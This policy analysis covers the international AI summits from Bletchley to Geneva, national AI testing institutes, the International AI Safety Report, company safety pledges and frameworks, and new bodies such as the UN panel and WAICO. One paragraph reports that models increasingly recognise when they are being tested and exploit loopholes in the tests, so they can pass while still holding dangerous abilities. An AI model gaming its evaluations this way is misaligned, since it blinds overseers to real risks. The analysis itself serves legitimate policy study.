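A closing text can start a mechanism if it assigns a task to a particular body, sets a date, provides money or arranges for someone to check the results. The 1985 Vienna resolution on ozone, for example, named an official and a date. The table shows which of these features each AI summit text contains, using the ministers' statement for Seoul.

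| Text | Body with a task | Date | Money | Review of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | None, only support for a research network | A further meeting in 2024 | None | None |
| Seoul | None, only support for national safety institutes and similar bodies | Proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Paris | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a platform for public-interest AI | A list of later conferences at which to follow up | None in the text | None |
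| New Delhi | None, only support for voluntary platforms, networks and principles | None | None | None |

The Paris summit did more than the others to create bodies. The energy observatory went to an agency that already had staff and data, and governments, foundations and companies separately promised the public-interest platform an initial $400 million. Both bodies covered subjects that France had added to the agenda. The summit assigned no work on how governments or developers manage dangerous systems, the subject Britain had founded the series to address.

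A summit can achieve something even if its closing text is weak. Alongside the declarations, Britain used Bletchley to launch a national safety institute and an international scientific report, and companies made safety pledges in Seoul. But none of the four texts assigns anyone to compare what signatories did with what they signed.

### Lost purpose or overdue inclusion

The agenda widened in stages. Bletchley dealt with frontier risks, Seoul added innovation and inclusion, and Paris added jobs, culture, energy and investment. New Delhi focused mainly on access to AI and its use in development. The Swiss ministries' paper describes Paris as the first summit not to focus on risks and safety.

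Critics see this as a loss of purpose. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to focus more on security risks and the speed of AI progress. Velasco and colleagues had warned a month earlier that competing forums could weaken political attention to the summits and cause their focus to drift. They argue that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations all discuss AI in general, but that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems. If the summits also discuss AI in general, governments lose their only meeting on those systems. A broader agenda also brings in many more technology companies, as well as disputes that have little to do with frontier models, such as those over social media.

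The case for widening the summits starts with the countries that were missing. Fewer than 30 countries negotiated the Bletchley text, although AI affects people everywhere. In 2024 a UN advisory body compared seven international AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. For some governments, their citizens' limited access to computing power or AI models' poor handling of their languages may be more urgent than the behaviour of the next frontier model. These governments have little reason to support rules on frontier AI if they can never raise their own concerns. Velasco and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want the summits to respond to the specific needs of the Global South, and note that a purely safety-focused summit can look preoccupied with AI's dangers.

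Both judgements have merit, though they apply to different tasks. A broad meeting is suitable for discussing who benefits from AI, but much less so for agreeing on safety measures for a handful of developers, most of them in the United States and China. The wider agenda and guest list cannot be the only reason no mechanism exists, since Bletchley had a narrow agenda and a small group of guests, and its text did not create one either. The wider agenda did make it easier for governments to drop a difficult subject without openly rejecting it, as they did with the Seoul ministers' proposals.

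### A series without a permanent staff

AI summits have no charter setting out who may attend, who may host or what they are for. Each host picks the subject and the guests, and its own civil servants do most of the preparation. Velasco and colleagues note that the main focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. Hosts also differ in money and expertise, and later hosts may know less about frontier AI safety than the early ones did.

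The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine, then twelve, and will reach sixteen before the next meeting. Longer gaps give officials more time to prepare and to carry out promises, but they also extend the period when only the next host is responsible for the series as a whole.

Judged by the five-part test, the summit series itself therefore has no agreed mandate, no permanent staff or budget, and no channel for reporting on conduct. Only the meeting recurs, because another government volunteers to host it.

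### The Oxford Martin proposals

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo by Velasco and colleagues on how to give the summit series more structure. Its 30 contributors include Julia Morse, who studied the FATF's lists, and Duncan Snidal, who studies informal organisations. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo, and one of its lead writers, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI and led the British preparations for Bletchley. The memo therefore benefits from unusual inside knowledge, but its verdict that the first two summits were successful is not fully independent.

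The memo compares options for five parts of the series.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional rotation, joint hosts | Rotation between regions, with countries in each region bidding |
| Who does the staff work? | The host, a small continuing team, an independent secretariat | A small continuing team alongside the host's own staff |
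| Who attends? | The host's choice, fixed membership, a core group plus guests, everyone | Two tracks with different membership |
| Who sets the agenda? | The host, parallel working groups, three successive hosts, a steering committee | Three successive hosts working together, guided by a committee |
| How often? | Once a year with continuing contacts, every six months, once a year with an interim meeting | Once a year with an interim technical meeting |

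The memo's central proposal is two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, with member countries chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over frontier developers. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. The leading AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries. A host could then choose its own themes for Track 2 without removing advanced AI from the agenda, because the Track 1 members would decide what they discussed.

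The three hosts would be the previous, current and next ones. The arrangement is modelled on the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree on a common 18-month programme. A country would know two years in advance that it would host, and would join the planning before its turn. If this arrangement had existed in 2024, Britain or South Korea would have had a formal part in planning Paris and could have insisted on a report about severe risks. France could still have treated the subject as minor, since under the memo, hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces.

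The continuing team would keep records and provide support from one summit to the next. It could have a few permanent members, with others appointed by each host. The memo advises against starting with a fully independent secretariat, which would need long negotiations and secure funding. Placing the team inside an existing organisation would create problems of trust. The OECD, for example, has the staff, but China is not a member.

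At the interim meetings, officials and technical experts from the core countries would discuss new scientific findings, follow progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next summit. These meetings come closest to providing the information that the five-part test requires. But the memo gives no budget and does not specify what data governments or companies would have to provide, who would publish the results, or what would happen to a participant that broke a promise. If governments adopted every proposal, they would have a good mechanism for running summits but only the beginnings of one for checking conduct.

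Velasco and colleagues also give a strong argument against their own plan. They think sustained political will matters more than any particular design, and that the loose format helped to create that will. A prime minister who can shape a summit around national interests has a reason to put time and prestige into it. Fixed rules would limit that freedom, and governments that felt too constrained might stop attending. A permanent body could therefore improve record-keeping while leaders lost interest in the summits. To address this, they propose adding structure gradually and only as far as participants support it.

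Events since January 2025 partly support this warning. The loose format kept governments interested, and attendance grew at both later summits, but it did not sustain political support for advanced AI safety, which was the memo's top priority. The fear of losing leaders' attention is therefore a better reason to let hosts run a broad summit than to let them decide whether the safety work continues.

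In their July update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated the case for the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The clearest change was that governments had named hosts through 2028. That resembles the original advice to choose hosts two years ahead, though nothing shows that the memo caused it. Meanwhile, the United Nations had begun a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all its members, which weakens the argument that the summit series must be where everyone has a voice.

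### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland became the next host by volunteering. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, suggested a Geneva summit to journalists during the Paris meeting, before the Swiss government had discussed the idea. Rösti wanted to hold it in 2026, but India held that year's summit. In January 2026 the government confirmed its offer after working closely with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced the choice of Geneva in New Delhi the following month, and the United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Under the Oxford Martin plan, only core countries could bid, and the memo's suggested list of them does not include Switzerland. Switzerland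 is still a sensible choice because it is neutral and has long experience of hosting negotiations, and the memo itself favours neutral venues so that all the major AI powers will come.

The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, and a series of preparatory events, "Road to Geneva", is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society (BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). An invitation-only roundtable met on 1 April 2026, and its organisers also collected written proposals through an open call. Ambassador Markus Reubi of the Swiss foreign ministry is the project lead (Digital Watch, *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*).

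In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience running an international institution with a permanent staff. The environment, transport, energy and communications ministry leads the preparations, and Gianotti coordinates them. The main event will cost about 6 million francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The budget is small for a global summit but roughly three times what the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention spends in a year. A few staff to work on AI between summits would not be expensive by comparison.

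The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has set two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. At the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, Rösti said Switzerland also wants developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). Two days later, he said international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)).

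At a forum in Bern that September, Rösti said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). International cooperation came second, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026), which noted that the heads of several global technology companies had just called for a slowdown so that people could better understand AI's dangers. Switzerland is following earlier hosts in using the summit to promote its own industry. This helps justify the expense to taxpayers, but it gives the organisers little reason to press for rules that investors might dislike.

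The official plans name no standing body that would continue after June 2027. The government speaks of "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect, which could mean anything from a research project to an inspectorate.

In October 2026, members of the Swiss parliament from every parliamentary group demanded that the summit put global AI risks at its centre (Schurter 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). The Green member Gerhard Andrey wrote in November that the government had hesitated at first but was now asking parliament to accept an all-party motion calling for greater ambition and the money to support it. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, independent testing of AI models, and a role for Geneva in critical AI like the one Basel has in banking.

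A more specific motion, from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, called for Switzerland to use the summit to start negotiations on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The government partly shared the concern but asked parliament to reject the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A summit host cannot make the United States or China accept such a treaty, and the American statement in New Delhi suggests how Washington would respond. But Andrey's comparison with Basel points to a less demanding option. The Basel Committee has no treaty either, but its members are regulators who can write what they agree on into their own countries' rules.

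## What the AI summits left behind: institutes, a scientific report and company pledges

The closing texts of the AI summits gave nobody the job of checking what signatories did, but three arrangements that governments and companies made alongside those texts have lasted: government institutes that test AI models, an international scientific report, and the safety pledges that companies made in Seoul. Whether the summits produced only words depends on how these three do on the five-part test.

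| | Institutes and their network | Scientific report | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From each national government | From the governments at Bletchley | Nobody has a mandate to check them |
| Staff and money | Plenty in Britain, little in the United States | A small secretariat, mostly British | None |
| Recurring task | Testing models, agreeing on methods | A new edition about once a year | Only the updates that companies choose to make |
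| Information about conduct | Some, where companies give access | General evidence, not a check on signatories | Published frameworks, where they exist |
| Consequences | None | None | None, except where a law has added them |

### Two institutes with very different resources

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Their technical staff test advanced models, for instance to find out how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised doubts about Britain's light-touch approach to AI, and the government responded with both the institute and the summit. Britain might well have founded its institute without the summit, but other countries would then have had less reason to copy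 it.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is not far below the $94 million budget of the OPCW, which oversees a global treaty on chemical weapons. In one recent study, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

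A regulator would need this kind of information, but AISI is not a regulator. It is part of the science ministry and works with developers through agreements such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not yet done so in 2025.

The American institute has far less money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the institute in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost.

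Its leadership has also been unstable. The director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the institute still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that its staff were now informally answering to a White House office. Closer contact with the White House could give the institute's findings more influence, but outsiders cannot judge whether politics has affected its work unless it publishes that work.

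### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco in November 2024, following up a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and has some of the leading open-weight developers, is not a member.

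The British and American institutes and the network have dropped "safety" from their names, while the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept it. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

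The new name reflects some change of purpose. The founding mission statement was about understanding the risks of advanced AI and reducing harm, while the British announcement of the new name emphasised public trust, adoption and jobs. But the network's practical work has changed less than its name, and the narrower, more technical name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

Much of that work concerns how to test models consistently. In joint exercises on Meta's Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and on AI agents in 2025, several member institutes ran similar tests on the same model and compared the results. Small differences in method, such as how long a model may work on a problem, can change its score, so two institutes could reach different conclusions about the same model.

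The network finished its first guidance document on this problem at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which is intended for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep. Members also published their own papers. In one, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. The network plans to work next on testing agents.

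The guidance could become more valuable if governments ever require inspections, because inspectors would need shared methods like these. For now, the network cannot require companies to submit models or members to publish their results. On the five-part test, it is a mechanism for developing methods, and it relies on national institutes for nearly everything else.

### A scientific report that recommends nothing

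The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi, with shorter updates in between. The summits have given the writers a regular deadline, even as the hosts moved on to other subjects.

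The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists a secretariat of 14 people, nine at Britain's AISI and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British state thus employs most of the permanent staff, and it also owns the copyright. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

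The panel gives only technical feedback and the writers have full control of the content, so no government can put a sentence in brackets or veto it, as it could in consensus drafting. But governments have not agreed to the conclusions, so they can more easily ignore them.

The report also makes no specific policy recommendations. That rule probably helps to keep countries with very different policies on the panel, and it protects the writers from accusations of lobbying. The report can still be useful without recommendations. The scientific panels under the Montreal Protocol also gained much of their influence by providing evidence, but the ozone treaty required governments to reassess their controls after the panels had reported. Organisers can present the AI report at a summit, but no meeting has to make a decision after receiving it.

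The report's scope narrowed as the summits' agenda grew, so the report has stayed closer to Bletchley's original purpose than the summits have. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as risks from the most capable systems. The 2026 edition concentrates on those risks and leaves the broader subjects to others, including the UN's new scientific panel.

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could then pass a test and still have a dangerous ability. This is a problem for the institutes and for companies that use tests to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold.

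### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers. They made four main promises:

- to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, as appropriate, during training;
- to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them;
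- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds;
- to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The third promise is unusually strong for a voluntary text because keeping it could require a company to give up its main product. The fourth promise is the easiest to check.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by December 2025. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that two of the eight had published something less than a full framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.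 The other six, including the French company Mistral, had published nothing of this kind. The paper still used the count of twelve frameworks when it appeared in June 2026, so we have no sign that many companies complied late.

The deadline did prompt companies to publish their frameworks. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. More than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February, just before the Paris summit. The Nuclear Security Summits similarly pushed governments to act on their promises to give up uranium.

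### What the frameworks contain

At the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a framework with all the main parts of what they had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six do all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

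*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8, with a median of 18. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, a phrase diplomats also use to avoid an obligation. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

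Stelling and colleagues, who gave these low scores, work at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management, and they used a standard that SaferAI researchers had helped to write. They also scored what companies had written down, not what they did. But a company that adopted the best practice for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing anything new, and this result does not depend on comparing AI with nuclear power.

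### One threshold applied and one promise withdrawn

In at least one case, a framework changed how a company released a model. Anthropic had defined a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections that made it harder to steal or trick into giving dangerous answers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for similar reasons.

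This is evidence that thresholds can matter, but only weak evidence that the Seoul commitments did, because Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Anthropic also ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response itself. The threshold led to a release with extra safeguards, so the case did not test whether a company would give up a product.

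In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, explaining that this was a collective action problem. By the same logic as in the ten-state example, a developer that pauses alone loses time and sales while its competitors build models with the same dangerous abilities. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as true when the companies made their promises in Seoul. A joint pledge was supposed to assure each company that the others would pause too, but it gave little assurance because nobody was checking.

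The policy director of METR, which had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, warned that moving away from clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without setting off an alarm. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, and further versions up to 3.4. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but outsiders then have to compare versions to see which promises still stand. Stelling and colleagues had already found frameworks that became weaker without a clear explanation.

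### The White House pledges as a comparison

An earlier set of promises better shows how companies behave when nobody checks. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

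They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, about whether the company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got one point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple 13, and the average was 53. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

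The study mainly measures how much evidence companies can show, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and they had not promised to publish evidence on most of the commitments. Some also develop few models and so have little to protect.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing information about risks, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 for the other ten companies. The members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are large or especially exposed to public attention and can afford staff to write safety reports. All six had also signed in the first round. Membership directly accounts for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, because two of the 30 questions concern a forum for sharing information.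 The forum may have helped with the rest, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors.

### Why checking fell to outsiders

Wang and colleagues identify the lack of a monitoring mechanism as a basic flaw in the White House pledges. The Seoul commitments had the same flaw. Britain and South Korea collected the signatures, but France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due, and the summit series had no permanent staff to check the frameworks against the promises.

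The safety institutes had the expertise to do it. But AISI depends on companies for access to their models, and publicly grading those companies could have put that access at risk. The hosts also wanted as many signatures as possible, and a promise of inspection would probably have reduced the number. We infer these reasons from the incentives involved, since neither host has explained the omission.

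*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the British institute, and rates the companies' voluntary commitments weakest in design. These are one analyst's ratings, but rules that companies write, interpret and enforce themselves would score badly on almost any such scale.

Outsiders have taken on part of the work. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a Seoul Commitment Tracker that civil society groups released after the Paris deadline. After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments. It has since published a review of how 13 developers report on the effects of their models, based on more than 150 documents. The review examined practices such as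 sharing data on how people use the models and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

In July 2026 the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field already had principles and that "what it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI). But *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (Partnership on AI, 2026) describes the hub as a public tracker on which organisations report their own actions. Self-reporting also limited the count of pledges from the Nuclear Security Summits. An outside tracker can show that a document is missing or has been reworded, but not whether a company's staff followed it.

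Companies keep making new pledges. They announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026, according to New Kerala's *India Unveils New Delhi AI Commitments for Inclusive Global Tech Future* (2026). In China, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Some of the others may run evaluations without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly has.

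### From pledge to law

The idea from the Seoul summit that companies should publish safety frameworks has had more effect through legislation than through the summits. The European Union, California and New York now all use it in their laws.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | 20 volunteers | Developers that sign; others must show compliance with the AI Act in another way | Large frontier developers | Large AI developers |
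| In effect from | May 2024 | Published July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time limit for the incident reports shown | None | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for safety incidents |
| Maximum fine in the law | None | Set by the AI Act, not the code | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

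These laws supply much of what the pledges lacked. Under the European code, developers send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which has staff to read them. California requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. Developers that made no pledge in Seoul have the same duties under these laws, which reduces the advantage of staying out.

The summit deserves only part of the credit. Companies had begun publishing such policies before Seoul, and the European Union was already writing its AI Act. But by 2025 legislators could draw on a dozen existing frameworks and require what leading companies had already shown they could do. The NIH had built on the Asilomar statement in a similar way.

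A weakness of the Californian approach is that each company largely writes the standard against which the state will judge it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A company that risks a fine for breaking its own promises also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment a month after the law took effect, though it gave a different reason and we know of no evidence that the law was the cause. Legislators could reduce the temptation to promise less by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents.

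The state laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a federal framework that would give the American testing centre a legal basis, add rules on frontier safety and override many state AI laws. The framework could strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on the federal rules that replace the state laws.

The White House has also returned to voluntary promises. Its Accord on Super Intelligence involves six leading developers, and officials may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would at least take on the continuing task that no one had after Seoul. Universities also checked their own gene-splicing laboratories in the 1970s, but the NIH could withhold their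 grants. Members of an AI body would have little reason to enforce a standard against each other without similar outside pressure, such as the threat of losing government contracts.

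## AI bodies founded outside the summit series

The safety laws in Europe, California and New York bind AI developers only where those governments have jurisdiction. Governments have set up four international arrangements outside the summit series: a United Nations scientific panel with a Global Dialogue to discuss its findings, a new organisation in Shanghai, a reporting framework that the OECD runs for the G7, and a dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China. None of the four yet has both the two leading AI powers as participants and a working procedure for checking developers or responding to what they do.

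| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Hiroshima reporting framework | US–China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN General Assembly | Agreement among its members | G7 governments | Understanding between two leaders |
| Staff and money | UN officials, with money from member states | A secretariat in Shanghai, with leadership unsettled in mid-2026 | OECD staff | The two governments' officials; nobody publicly assigned to the channel |
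| Recurring task | A yearly report for three years; one more Dialogue session | Training, joint research and matching projects with partners | Publishing companies' reports | Further exchanges, and alerts after incidents |
| Information about conduct | General evidence | None among its stated priorities | Companies' own answers | Whatever one government tells the other |
| Leading powers inside | United States and China | China | United States | United States and China |

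### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both by resolution the following year. Such texts often produce no further action, but the governments that adopted the Compact had a permanent assembly in which to act on it.

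The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel's first report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights and the safety of children. It warns that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It adds that governments need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

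The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations, so the UN panel may look redundant. The best case for having both is that some governments may trust a UN panel more than the older report, which depends on a mostly British secretariat. But Tucker, Dignum and three other researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's preliminary report does not establish that the panel is independent.

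The Global Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo in Geneva, the venue for the 2027 AI summit. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN chaired it. The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

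This split makes it harder for the Dialogue to continue the work that Bletchley began, since most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. The United States, which has such developers, took part only at working level. White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Later that month, the Forum for Cooperation on AI held an off-the-record discussion of the summer's meetings. Several participants thought the Dialogue had gone fairly well, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would come next.

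The panel's three-year mandate also outlasts the Dialogue's, which currently allows only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The panel's second annual report will go to that session. If the panel keeps to a yearly schedule, its third report will have no Dialogue to receive it. The General Assembly could easily authorize another session, and the high-level review of the Compact, which coincides with the New York meeting, gives it an occasion to do so. But another session would not by itself make anyone act on the evidence, because the UN, unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, has no controls to reassess when its panel reports.

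### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in the same city. The UN secretary-general attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries soon followed.

SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists all 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. The list does not include the United States, Japan, any member of the European Union, or India, the host of the 2026 AI summit.

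WAICO has a more conventional structure than anything the AI summits created. A Council of member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers. Any state may join.

The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force (Magliveras 2026), which is unusually few. The Montreal Protocol's much higher threshold protected governments from making costly cuts alone. WAICO requires no comparable sacrifice, so its members need that protection less, and a low threshold lets it start quickly.

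The voting rules make it hard for one government to block a decision. Two thirds of the members must be present, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. Magliveras puts the number at 13, just short of two thirds. With only three members, two could meet and decide together. States that ratify late might then join an organisation whose working rules a very small group had written. China proposed WAICO and hosts its headquarters, so it would have great influence if it were one of the first three.

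WAICO's first priority is capacity building, through training, joint research and technological cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI. The founders say they want to reduce risks and promote safe AI, but none of these priorities involves inspecting developers or checking members' conduct against a standard. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes a more ambitious WAICO with the authority to harmonise safety standards and carry out monitoring. The organisation governments founded looks more like a development agency. We expect China to pay much of the cost, because many of the other members have limited means.

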